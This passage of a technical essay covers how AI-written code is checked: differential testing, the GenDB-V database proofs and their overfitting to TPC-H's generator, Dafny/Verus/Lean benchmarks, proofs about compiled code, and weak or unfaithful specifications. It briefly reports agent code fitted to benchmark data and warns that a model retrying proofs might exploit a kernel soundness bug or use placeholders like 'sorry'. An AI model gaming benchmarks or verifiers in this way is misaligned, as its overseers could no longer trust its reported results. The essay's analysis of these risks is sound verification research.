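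A reference program can serve as the specification for the agent too. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but not read. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised set of 50 such tasks, reports that the documentation covers only part of the programs' behaviour and that four leading agents used 23% to 34% of their actions to run the original program and see what it did. This is inductive synthesis in which the synthesiser chooses its own examples. In the original benchmark, every grading test had to pass on the real program and fail on a dummy, which removes tests that any program would pass.

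Differential testing has found many bugs in mature software. Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, led to reports of 79 bugs in the compiler GCC and 202 in LLVM. In about six years of processor time, it found no case where the formally verified parts of another compiler, CompCert, produced wrong code.

Two correct programs can produce different outputs. A database query that doesn't specify an order may return its rows in any order, so a comparison has to ignore the order or it will report false errors. Matching outputs can also both be wrong, and when outputs differ, the error is sometimes in the reference program. In tests at Cornell University, the research database Umbra returned an empty result for a query, while two other systems returned the same non-empty result. The cause was a bug in how Umbra calculated minimums and maximums, which a later version fixed.

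Those tests come from *Stop Handcrafting Your Engine! GenDB-V* (Lao and Trummer, 2026), which also shows what happens when the comparison covers too few inputs. Bespoke OLAP is a system in which a language model writes fast code for particular database queries and checks the results against a reference system. Lao and Trummer read its code for 28 query templates (queries with blanks for values such as a date) and built databases that satisfied the declared rules but broke assumptions in the code. The code gave wrong answers for 16 of the 28 templates. One piece of code assumed that no order had more than 64 lines, and another stored prices in a number type too small to hold some valid totals.

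Some of these databases contain odd values, such as negative fiscal years, and Lao and Trummer were assessing a competitor. But two of the failures did not need a specially built database. On the original data, one query returned 21 rows instead of 22 when given a currency that had not come up during development.

### A proved database, timed on known queries

GenDB-V, Lao and Trummer's own system, replaces the comparison with a proof. AI agents write both the query code and a proof that a verifier can check. The proof shows that the code returns a result allowed by a formal definition of the query language, for every database that obeys the declared rules and every permitted value in the blanks. If an intermediate number exceeds its limits, the code may report an error instead.

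The proof does not cover speed. Lao and Trummer measured that, mainly on TPC-H, a public benchmark with 22 query templates and generated data. When the agents could also design how the data was stored, their code was on average 51.6 times as fast as DuckDB, a widely used database, and 22 times as fast as Umbra. Like a test, a timing is only an example. It holds for one query on one database, and an engine that is faster there may be slower elsewhere.

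Another weakness of timings is that a wrong program can be very fast. Slides from DBTest, a 2018 workshop on testing databases, include an implementation of a TPC-H query that is just a single "return" statement. The GenDB-V proof rules out that kind of speed but still allows other kinds.

Thomas Neumann, the researcher behind Umbra, examined the results in *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026), a post on the Database Architects blog. The queries in a smaller version of TPC-H read about 15 gigabytes in total. On Neumann's machine, reading that much data from memory takes about 280 milliseconds, and Umbra answers all the queries in about 540 milliseconds. An engine that read the same data could therefore be about twice as fast as Umbra, but not 22 times. GenDB-V got most of its advantage from preparation done when the data was loaded. For one query, the agents had stored a list of suppliers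 sorted by account balance, so the query only had to read the top of the list. Lao and Trummer's rules prohibited storing answers but allowed sorted indexes like this.

In a second setting the agents had to leave the data in plain arrays, and the speed-up over Umbra was much smaller. Neumann found that some of the remaining speed-up came from knowledge of the data generator. The generator numbers its customers 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the code looked for customer k directly at row k − 1. It used a similar formula for orders. If the row was wrong, the code fell back to a very slow search, so the answer was always correct, as the proof requires. That search never runs on data from the official generator. But deleting the first customer would shift all the others by one row, so every guess would miss and the query would use the slow search.

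Lao replied in the comments that the observations were correct. In Lao's view, GenDB-V builds a specialised engine for one customer's data and queries, so it may use any property that the storage guarantees or the customer declares, but not one that holds only because of how the generator happened to produce the data. According to *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026), a blog post by an AI agent that quotes later comments, Lao also conceded that the paper's title presents "a possible future as if it were a present fact".

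In the revised paper, Lao and Trummer test the criticism with held-out data. Agents first built 86 databases designed to slow down their own plain-array code for TPC-H, then rewrote the code to cope with them. Lao and Trummer timed the code from before and after the rewrite on 29 other databases that no agent had seen. These databases varied in table size, row order, gaps between keys and other features. A run counts as very slow if it hits its time limit, or if it takes more than a second and more than ten times as long as the fastest system.

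| System | Original database: total time | Very slow runs (of 198) | Held-out databases: total time | Very slow runs (of 5,060) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuckDB | 1,310 s | 47 | 4,018 s | 26 |
| Umbra | 567 s | 9 | 3,443 s | 22 |
| GenDB-V, first code | 165 s | 0 | 13,827 s | 1,215 |
| GenDB-V, revised code | 182 s | 0 | 141 s | 0 |

Neumann's criticism holds for the first code. It was the fastest system on the database it was tuned for, but about a quarter of its runs on the held-out databases were very slow. Its answers were always correct, but its speed had been fitted to the examples. The revised code was about 8% slower on the original database and had no very slow runs on the held-out ones.

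The totals exaggerate its lead over the other two systems, because five runs of a single query account for about 3,000 seconds of each rival's time. Without those runs, DuckDB would have needed roughly 1,000 seconds and Umbra 440, both still well above 141 seconds. The revised code's main weakness was its reliance on row order. When rows were no longer stored in key order, it took about 1.4 times as long as Umbra.

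Lao and Trummer applied this step only to the plain-array code for TPC-H. The code behind the 22-fold speed-up uses custom storage and remains specialised to the original database. The held-out databases also keep TPC-H's 22 query templates, which the agents knew when they wrote the code. Lao has promised to report speed on a harder test, using new queries that a separate agent writes after the engine is frozen.

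## Proving AI-written code against a formal specification

GenDB-V's first code ran slowly on unfamiliar databases, but its answers were still correct because the proof covered every permitted database. For an ordinary function, the verifier has to show that every input that meets the precondition leads to an output that meets the postcondition. If the code has no loops, as in "if x ≥ y then x else y", the verifier can follow each path through it once. A loop can run any number of times, so the verifier can't follow every path separately. Whoever writes the code, person or model, therefore has to supply a loop invariant, a condition that is true before the first pass through the loop and still true after every pass.

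### An integer square root and its invariant

Manna and Waldinger's integer square root of n is the whole number z for which z² ≤ n < (z + 1)². The following function computes it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method Isqrt(n: int) returns (z: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures z*z <= n < (z+1)*(z+1)
{
  z := 0;
  var s := 1;
  while s <= n
    invariant z >= 0 && z*z <= n && s == (z+1)*(z+1)
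    decreases n - s
  {
    z := z + 1;
    s := s + 2*z + 1;
  }
}
```

The "requires" line is the precondition and the "ensures" line is the postcondition. Before and after each pass through the loop, s equals (z + 1)², the next square after z². The function gets from one square to the next by adding an odd number. For n = 10, z and s start at 0 and 1, then become 1 and 4, 2 and 9, and 3 and 16. The loop stops there because 16 is larger than 10, and the function returns 3.

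From these lines the verifier derives four proof obligations, which are statements it has to prove for all integers n, z and s:

1. The invariant holds at the start. With z = 0 and s = 1, its three parts are 0 ≥ 0, 0 ≤ n and 1 = 1. The precondition gives the second.
2. Each pass preserves the invariant. Suppose it holds and s ≤ n, so the loop runs again. The new z is z + 1, and its square is the old s, which is at most n. The new s is (z + 1)² + 2(z + 1) + 1, which equals (z + 2)², the next square.
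3. When the loop stops, the postcondition holds. At that point s > n, so (z + 1)² > n, and the invariant adds z² ≤ n.
4. The loop does stop. The "decreases" line names a quantity, n − s, that is at least 0 whenever a pass begins and gets smaller with each pass. A whole number can't do that forever.

The first two obligations form a proof by induction on the number of passes, so the result holds whether n is 10 or a number with a thousand digits.

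The verifier uses nothing about the loop except its invariant. Without the clause z*z <= n, it could not rule out the loop ending with z = 1000 and s = 1001² for n = 10, so it would reject the function even though the code is correct. A failed proof can therefore mean either a bug or a missing annotation.

The verifier treats calls between functions in a similar way. When a function calls Isqrt, the verifier has to prove that the number passed is not negative, and can then rely on Isqrt's postcondition without examining its loop. It can therefore check a large program one function at a time.

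### Solvers and kernels

Dafny sends its proof obligations to an SMT solver, the usual verifier in SyGuS tools. Verus does the same for programs in Rust, a language for systems software. If the solver proves every obligation, the user doesn't have to write a proof. But no algorithm can settle every statement that multiplies unknown integers, so the solver sometimes stops without an answer and the user has to add hints. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) lists assertions, loop invariants and "decreases" clauses among the annotations that users often have to write, and calls them a barrier because most developers have never studied the logic involved.

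Lean requires more work from the user. A Lean file contains the function and a separate theorem about it. To prove the theorem, the user writes commands called tactics, which break a goal into smaller ones until nothing is left to prove. The tactics produce a complete proof, and the kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks every step, so a faulty tactic can't make a false theorem pass. The square-root loop would become a recursive function in Lean, and its invariant would become the induction hypothesis.

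### A benchmark of 12,504 specifications

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues measured how well language models could do this work. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications, of which 3,029 are in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. The specifications came from existing benchmarks, programming puzzles and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and language models translated many of them from one language to another. One task is to add two numbers written as lists of binary digits. Its postcondition requires the result to contain only 0s and 1s and to represent the sum of the two inputs.

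The model receives the specification with gaps for the code and the proof. If the verifier rejects its answer, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to five times on most tasks. A script also looks for tricks that would get round the verifier, such as Lean's "sorry", a placeholder that stands for a missing proof. Bursuc and colleagues ran nine models without any special training:

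| Language | Tasks scored | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | Claude Opus 4.1: 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | 2,166 | GPT-5: 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | GPT-5: 17.9% | 27% |

The table omits specifications that failed quality checks, as well as 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications, of which GPT-5 solved 38%.

The figures in the last column are the ones usually quoted. A sound verifier rejects a wrong program no matter how many attempts came before it, so a user can run all nine models and keep any answer it accepts. Repeated attempts are a danger only if the verifier has a bug, which a model may stumble on if it tries often enough. If tests had decided which answers were right, extra attempts would have made these figures misleading.

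Bursuc and colleagues found that models wrote the code easily and had more trouble with invariants, assertions and tactics. Longer solutions failed more often. Adding an English description of the task to one group of problems made no significant difference. On the simpler job of adding the annotations to existing Dafny programs, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1.

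### Why the rates differ between languages

Dafny's integers have no largest value, but Rust's have a fixed size, so Verus requires a proof that the result of every calculation fits. A version of Isqrt that uses unsigned 64-bit integers fails when n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest such integer, because z reaches 2³² − 1 and s should become 2⁶⁴, which is one too large to store. The bug affects only about one in two billion possible inputs, so random tests would almost certainly miss it, but Verus would reject the function. The model would then have to change the code or restrict n, and prove more than it would in Dafny. Verus also has separate types for the mathematical numbers in specifications and the machine numbers in running code, and the translated tasks often failed to match them up properly. Verus is also newer than Dafny, so models have seen fewer examples of it.

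For Lean, Bursuc and colleagues mainly blame the training data, which contained more proofs about mathematics than about code. The models also got little feedback, seeing the remaining goals at most five times per task, whereas a person writing a Lean proof sees them after every tactic.

One group of 603 tasks accounts for much of the gap between Lean and Verus. These tasks, based on the numerical library NumPy, used a recent Lean feature for reasoning about code with preconditions and postconditions, and the nine models together solved 7.6% of them. Without that group and its translations, the success rates would be about 33% for Lean, 40% for Verus and 84% for Dafny. The results therefore depend on how familiar the models of 2025 were with each tool, as well as how hard the tools are to use.

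Most of the solutions were under 100 lines long, and models have since helped write much larger proofs. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that rejects programs with unsafe references to data. According to slides from Lean (2026), the proof has 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled the routine cases, but Sergey had to find the new proof strategies, and working out how to reason about function calls took two days.

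### From fuzz tests to proofs about compiled code

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) describes a collaboration with the start-up Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing open-source software. A fuzz test is a small program that passes arbitrary bytes to a library and reports any crash. Like a property-based test, it contains a specification, in this case that no input may crash the program, but checks it on only a sample of inputs. Anthropic and Theorem converted the same tests into formal specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each specification requires the program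 to exit normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude proved the property for 239 fuzz tests, and the work took a few weeks.

The proofs are about machine code, the instructions that a processor executes, rather than the source code that people read. The team compiled each test and its library for RISC-V, an open processor design, and Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant that also relies on a kernel. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines.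 Either total is too much for anyone to read, but Rocq's kernel checks every step, so nobody has to.

If a library has a bug that a fuzz test could reach, the property is false and cannot be proved. Attempts to prove it therefore exposed bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, and prepared fixes for them. A proof for a library that needed a fix can cover only the corrected code, so it gives users of the older version no assurance. Anthropic has published the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications Claude could not prove, and some of the components the proofs rely on, and has invited others to check them.

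The guarantee applies to a model of a computer that runs one single-threaded program, with all its libraries built in, on RISC-V and Linux with a fixed amount of memory. It does not cover faults in real hardware or the parts of each library that the fuzz tests don't reach.

A proof about the RISC-V program does not carry over to most servers and laptops, which use x86 or Arm chips, because the same source code compiles to different instructions for each type of processor. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a machine-checked proof covering a Linux process that runs an x86 program from start to finish. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 believe it is the first published proof of its kind. Leip writes that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

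### No memory error, or the right answer

A program can satisfy Anthropic's property and still be useless. A version of Isqrt that always returns 0 never crashes, and neither does the login function that accepts one secret code for every account. The property is still practical because it applies to almost any program without anyone having to write down what the program is for. It is also valuable for security, since an attacker can sometimes use a memory error to take control of a program.

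Proving that a program does its job requires a specification for that particular program. OpenNET mentions two examples from the same project. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression format, conforms to RFC 1950, the format's published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof in Verus that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard implementation. The team then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. This comparison was useful despite the proof, because a proof can only relate the interpreter to a formal description of Python, which might differ from what CPython does.

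The lean-zip project aimed at functional correctness from the start. According to kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*, ten AI agents built it and proved it correct autonomously. Leo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, writes in *Lean* (2026), the slides for a talk given in March, that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted the C library zlib to Lean, passed the test suite, and then proved the code correct "for every possible input".

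The theorem, which de Moura prints in the slides of a later talk, is slightly narrower. It guarantees that decompression returns the original data at every compression level, but only for data smaller than one gibibyte (1,024³ bytes). It also covers only lean-zip's own decompressor, so the evidence that other programs can read the compressed files comes from tests, not from the theorem.

A post on jmason.ie (2026) quotes the results of a later attack on lean-zip using Claude and the fuzzer AFL. The attack produced no out-of-bounds array reads in the C code that Lean generates, but it found two bugs. One was a denial-of-service fault that no specification excluded. The other was a heap overflow in the C++ runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The lean-zip proofs assume that the runtime is correct. A proof about a complete compiled program cannot assume this, because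 the runtime is part of the machine code.

### The trusted base

The runtime belongs to lean-zip's trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. The specification always belongs to it. The rest depends on how the proof was made:

| Kind of proof | What checks the proof | What the proof is about | What else has to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verus function | SMT solver, and the tool that writes the obligations | Rust source code | Verus's rules for what Rust code does; Rust compiler; hardware |
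| lean-zip | Lean's kernel | Lean program | Lean's compiler and runtime; C compiler; hardware |
| Lean model of an existing program | Lean's kernel | The model | The match between model and program; the program's compiler; hardware |
| Anthropic and Theorem's proofs | Rocq's kernel | RISC-V machine code | Formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux; hardware |

People worry least about the kernel, but it can have bugs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model will have to try again. Kleppmann considers it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past such a small program. In 2026, however, Lean's kernel was found to have a soundness bug, a fault that can let a false statement pass as a theorem. The developers have since repaired it, and de Moura's blog published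 a postmortem on 1 August.

A kernel bug matters more when a model writes the proofs, because a model that keeps trying until the kernel accepts something may find the bug and exploit it, while a mathematician is unlikely to stumble on it. A second, independent checker reduces this risk, and Lean can export its proofs for such a check. Keles reports that a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs.

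Someone also has to run the check. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes how Anthropic asked the post's author to examine a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof had 13 million lines, and the author's computer quickly ran out of memory. The author made no claims about the proof until the code compiled on a machine lent by Anthropic, which had 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

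Compilers are a larger risk than kernels, judging by the hundreds of bugs that Csmith exposed in GCC and LLVM. A proof about source code holds for the running program only if the compiler preserves the code's meaning. Proofs about compiled code do not depend on the compiler, and Keles gives a second advantage. Proofs about source code need a separate formal description of each programming language, whereas programs in all of these languages compile to the same machine instructions. But the descriptions of the processor and of Linux are still large, and a mistake in either could undermine every proof that relies on it.

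The link between model and code is weakest when someone models an existing program in Lean and then proves theorems about the model. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 do this for the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. The work led to 16 fixes for bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the timing of events. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but point out that the exercise did not establish whether the code is correct. Although a bug found in the model can be confirmed in the program, a theorem about the model applies to the program only if the two behave alike, and a model can easily leave out the detail that causes a failure.

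Translation tools make the link between a program and its formal model more reliable. Aeneas, for example, automatically converts a large part of Rust into Lean, so the user has to trust one translator instead of a new handwritten model for each program. Without such a tool, the user can run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results. This is called differential testing, and its evidence that the model matches the program is again a finite list of examples.

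### Cheaper proofs and what they leave out

Supporters of formal verification argue that AI has removed its main obstacle, the labour of writing proofs. By Dafny's figures, the proofs for the verified compiler CompCert have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. When people had to write such proofs, verification was worthwhile only for a few critical programs. Kleppmann expects AI to change this by greatly reducing the labour, and would then prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. De Moura makes a similar case for Lean, where code and proofs share one language and the user relies on a small kernel. The lean-zip project supports both arguments, since de Moura describes it in his slides as something that "was not expected to be possible yet".

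The expert work that proofs require remains an objection, though a weaker one than before. Sergey's estimate suggests that AI cut the time for the Move proof to about a quarter, but a specialist still worked on it for more than five weeks. Leip says the x86 project also combined leading models with expert human guidance. The Anthropic proofs took only weeks, but they covered a property that fits almost any program and started from fuzz tests that other people had already written. A company that wants to verify its billing software has no such starting point. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, see specification and modelling as the new bottleneck.

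Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification, warns that people hear "formally verified software" and assume the whole program is correct, when a proof covers only particular properties. Keles would drop the phrase and have people name the properties they verified and everything they trusted. The misunderstanding matters less for CompCert and the verified operating-system kernel seL4, because researchers staked their reputations on those proofs, reviewers examined them, and other teams built on them, though bugs still turned up in both. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, far more than reviewers can examine in the same way.

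Some software may have no useful specification. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define what the engine must do, but a good seat depends on taste and on who is sitting in it. Someone could still prove that a button always responds to a click, but they can't write a formula for whether people will understand what it is for.

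## Whether the specification says what was meant

Even when people can write a formula, it may not express what they meant. A verifier can't detect the mismatch, because the intention exists only in someone's mind or in a few sentences of English.

*Verus-SpecGym* describes the intention as a set of input-output pairs, namely those that the user would accept. A formal specification is faithful if it accepts exactly the same pairs. It can accept too much or too little, in its precondition or in its postcondition. Suppose the task is to find the first position of a number k in a sorted array, or to return −1 if k is missing:

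| Fault | In the search task | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition accepts wrong outputs | Any position that holds k will do | A program that returns a later position verifies |
| Postcondition rejects correct outputs | −1 is not allowed | No program verifies, because no answer is left when k is missing |
| Precondition drops an assumption | The array may be unsorted | A correct binary search fails to verify |
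| Precondition adds an assumption | No number may occur twice | A program that is wrong on repeated numbers verifies |

A failed proof prompts someone to look for the cause. When the postcondition is too weak, as it was for the arbiter that never grants anything, the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look. The same happens when the precondition assumes too much. If it requires that no number occur twice, any match is also the first match, so a binary search meant to return the first k will verify even if it returns whichever k it finds. Searching for 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], it looks at the middle item first and returns position 2, although the first 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. The verifier would reject a call from verified code that might pass an array with repeats, but if the array comes from a file or from unverified code, nothing checks it for repeats.

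In the extreme case, nothing satisfies an added assumption. If a precondition requires both n > 5 and n < 5, every program verifies, because no valid input exists on which it could be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a 2026 paper by Cornish and colleagues. A language model had to translate a deliberately false claim into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. Cornish and colleagues found this kind of silent correction in every specially trained translator they tested, and it was worst in those that translated correct claims best.

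Experts also make mistakes in specifications. IronFleet is a distributed system that its developers wrote and verified in Dafny. Its code ensured that a request took effect only once, even if it arrived twice, but its specification did not require this. In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues turned off the code that removes duplicate requests, and the system still passed verification. A later tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and each bug let an incorrect program pass.

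### Counting the outputs a specification allows

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, classify specifications by the number of outputs they allow for each valid input. The integer square root shows the four possibilities:

| Precondition | Postcondition | Outputs allowed for n = 10 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| n ≥ 0 | z² ≤ n < (z + 1)² | 3 | Strong: exactly one output for every valid input |
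| n ≥ 0 | z² ≤ n | −3 to 3 | Weak: more than one output for some valid input |
| n ≥ 0 | z² = n | none | Infeasible: no output for some valid input |
| n > 5 and n < 5 | any | 10 is not a valid input | Vacuous: no valid inputs |

The classification depends only on the formula, so nobody has to know what its author meant. For a weak or strong specification, the tool DafnyCert tries to produce a certificate, a file that anyone can check by running Dafny.

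A certificate of weakness contains a second program that verifies against the same specification as the original, and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. One benchmark method takes the heights of a ladder's rungs and the longest step a climber can take, and returns the smallest number of rungs the climber needs added to reach the top. The benchmark had labelled its specification strong, but the postcondition is only "result ≥ 0". The certificate replaces the method's body with a line that sets the result to 0, and Dafny verifies the new version. On a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1, the original method returns 462, for the missing rungs at heights 1 to 462, and the replacement returns 0.

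DafnyCert finds such programs by mutation, making small changes to the original such as adding 1 to a result or swapping two items in a list. It keeps the mutants that still verify, runs them and the original on random valid inputs, and stops when their outputs differ. The crudest mutation replaces the body with default values, as in the ladder example. This mutation alone exposed 69% of a sample of 431 weak specifications. A program that ignored its input could satisfy any of those it exposed.

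A certificate of strength is a proof that a specification allows only one output for each input. To get one, DafnyCert writes a short method that calls the original twice with the same input, then has Dafny try to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny relies only on the postcondition when it reasons about a call, so the proof must hold for any two outputs the specification allows.

The postcondition for the integer square root, z² ≤ n < (z + 1)², allows at most one result for each n. It excludes negative results, since (z + 1)² is smaller than z² when z is negative. Suppose two results y and z both satisfy it, and y is smaller. Then y + 1 ≤ z, and since neither is negative, (y + 1)² ≤ z² ≤ n. But the postcondition for y requires n < (y + 1)², which is a contradiction.

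A specification with contradictory assumptions would pass this check vacuously, because Dafny can prove anything from them. DafnyCert therefore also has Dafny try to prove "false" from the same assumptions and rejects the certificate if Dafny succeeds. This catches many contradictions but not all, since Dafny may fail to find one.

### What the certificates revealed

Silva and colleagues obtained a certificate for each of 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks, VeriEquivBench and Dafny-Synthesis. DafnyCert produced 3,570 of them by itself. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote another 336 for about $90, and the researchers wrote the remaining four by hand. The agent's certificates passed the same check as the others.

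The certificates classify 3,323 of the specifications as weak and 587 as strong. VeriEquivBench includes weak specifications on purpose, so we can infer little about specifications in general from the high share of weak ones. In Dafny-Synthesis, only 51 of 218 are weak.

In VeriEquivBench, a language model wrote both the specifications meant to be strong and those meant to be weak. Silva and colleagues looked at the files that contain a single method, so that each label clearly belongs to one specification. Of the 359 specifications labelled strong, 252 (70.2%) were weak. The rate among all the model's attempts at strong specifications may be lower, because the study had to leave out 2,612 methods that Dafny could not verify, and a program is easier to verify against a weak specification than against a strong one.

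People who labelled the Dafny-Synthesis specifications by hand did much better, but in 19 of their 20 disagreements with the certificates, they too had mistaken a weak specification for a strong one.

A weak specification may be what its author intended. If two routes between cities tie for shortest, a program that has to find a shortest route can return either, and a specification that accepted only one would reject correct programs. A strong specification can still be wrong. A formula that requires the smaller of two integers allows exactly one output, but it is the wrong specification for a function that should return the larger. In the one remaining Dafny-Synthesis disagreement, the specification determined a unique behaviour, but not the one in the task description.

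A certificate of weakness therefore proves a fault only if the task has a single right answer. Otherwise, it narrows the question to one input and two outputs. In the ladder example, someone who has never seen a Dafny postcondition can answer that question. A climber who can move up only one unit at a time cannot reach a rung at height 463 without help, so an output of 0 is wrong.

### Checking a formula with examples

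Tests can check a specification as well as a program. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, gave language models 110 small Dafny programs with comments and tests, and asked for the preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. Dafny then checked each test without running it, by trying to prove the expected output from the postcondition alone, ignoring the program's body.

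One of the programs searches an array for a number and returns a position where it occurs, or −1. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that required the number to be absent if the result is −1, and to be at that position if the result is 0 or more. It did not restrict results below −1, so a program that always returned −5 would satisfy it. The original program verified, because it never returns −5. But a test required the position of 2 in [3, 2, 1, 3] to be 1, and Dafny could not prove this from a postcondition that also allows −5. Adding "the result is at least −1 and less than the array's length" fixed the fault.

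Proving the expected output from the postcondition checks more than an ordinary test, which shows only what one program outputs. The proof shows that every program that satisfies the specification gives that output on that input. Attempting such a proof would also expose the weak median property from the earlier section on tests, that at least half the items are no larger than the result and at least half are no smaller. A tester could not prove from that property that median([1, 2, 3, 4]) = 2.5, because it allows any number from 2 to 3.

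Tests of this kind can miss a postcondition that is too strong. In another attempt, Claude required the search to return the first occurrence, which the comment had not asked for, and the ordinary tests still passed. To catch such faults, Faria and colleagues wrote statements that Dafny should fail to prove. The number 3 is at positions 0 and 3 of [3, 2, 1, 3], so Dafny should not be able to prove that the result is 0. With Claude's postcondition, Dafny did prove it, which revealed the extra requirement.

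Such faults were rare in this study. Of 165 failed attempts by Claude, excluding syntax errors and timeouts, there were seven in which the program had verified and only the tests revealed that the postcondition was too weak or missing. For 106 of the 110 programs, the final preconditions and postconditions were logically equivalent to those of an expert. In the other four, a precondition was too weak or a postcondition too strong, and Claude corrected all four after the verifier proved a statement that should have failed.

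Tests can miss errors in a specification, just as they can in a program. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, asked 24 language models to write preconditions and postconditions as Python functions for 40 tasks. They first checked the answers with hand-written tests that covered every branch of the reference programs, then generated more tests automatically, using deliberately altered programs to produce wrong outputs. The new tests found faults in 32 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's postconditions, 9.6% of those that had passed the hand-written tests.

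No model solved the task of returning the string with the longest run of a repeated letter. The best attempts passed 93% of the tests but counted "11" as a run, even though the description mentions only letters. Prasetya and colleagues say that a human programmer might miss this too.

### How well models write specifications

*Verus-SpecGym* tested newer models in May 2026 on 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. The agent received each problem in English and had to write a precondition and a postcondition for Verus. It could run the verifier and see results on three sample cases, and had up to 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem.

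The researchers tested each specification on hidden examples of valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and wrong outputs. Many came from "hacks", inputs that competitors had written to break one another's solutions. A Verus specification is a logical statement, which a computer can't normally run, so the researchers extended a Verus feature that turns specifications into ordinary Rust code. If the verifier could not settle an example by proof, the evaluator ran the Rust code on it.

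| Model | Passed all four kinds | Passed valid inputs and correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6, the best open model | 25.5% | 29.1% |

The columns differ because some specifications accept everything they should but also something they should not. Almost one in five of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications had this fault. This is the dangerous kind of fault, and a test suite containing only correct behaviour would have missed every case. One specification, for example, accepted pairs of numbers with a common factor, although the problem asked for coprime pairs.

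The models often understood the problem well enough to program it, even when their specification was faulty. On 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification and each input had only one correct output, it solved 153 (82%) when asked for a Python program. Having the same model judge its own specifications helped only partly, since it approved 49 of 191 that the examples had shown to be wrong.

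*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores. The researchers asked six models to write specifications in Rocq for 164 short Python tasks. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 46 tasks (28%). But a specification counted as successful only if a language model could prove in Rocq that it accepts every correct example, with about 756 examples per task. A failure may therefore mean that the specification is wrong, or that the model could not find the proof.

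Yang and colleagues measured this effect by applying the same test to specifications that experts had written and reviewed, and only 50 of the 164 passed. Gemini's specifications therefore scored almost as well as the experts', a result that reflects the prover more than the specifications. Gemini's clearest failures were in syntax, with 36 of its 164 specifications failing to compile.

### From English to hardware

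Hardware specifications need temporal logic, which few engineers can write. In *Natural Synthesis*, Schmitt and colleagues wrote English descriptions of their 57 families of circuits, each at the largest size in the competition, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to translate them into the competition's formal language. Because they already had the correct formulas, they could use Spot, the automata toolkit, to test whether each translation was equivalent. They repeated the experiment three times, so the results are averages:

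| Result of the translation | Number of descriptions |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent to the correct formula | 9.3 |
| Proved not equivalent | 8.7 |
| Undecided after 30 minutes | 26.3 |
| Still had syntax errors after three attempts | 12.7 |

The undecided cases are the largest group, so the table gives no reliable estimate of how often the translations were right. A translation that is not equivalent may still be reasonable, because an English description can be ambiguous and the translation may reflect a stricter reading than the researchers intended.

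Schmitt and colleagues also asked Gemini for Verilog modules. It could use the translated formula or work directly from the English. They checked the modules against both the correct formula and the translated one:

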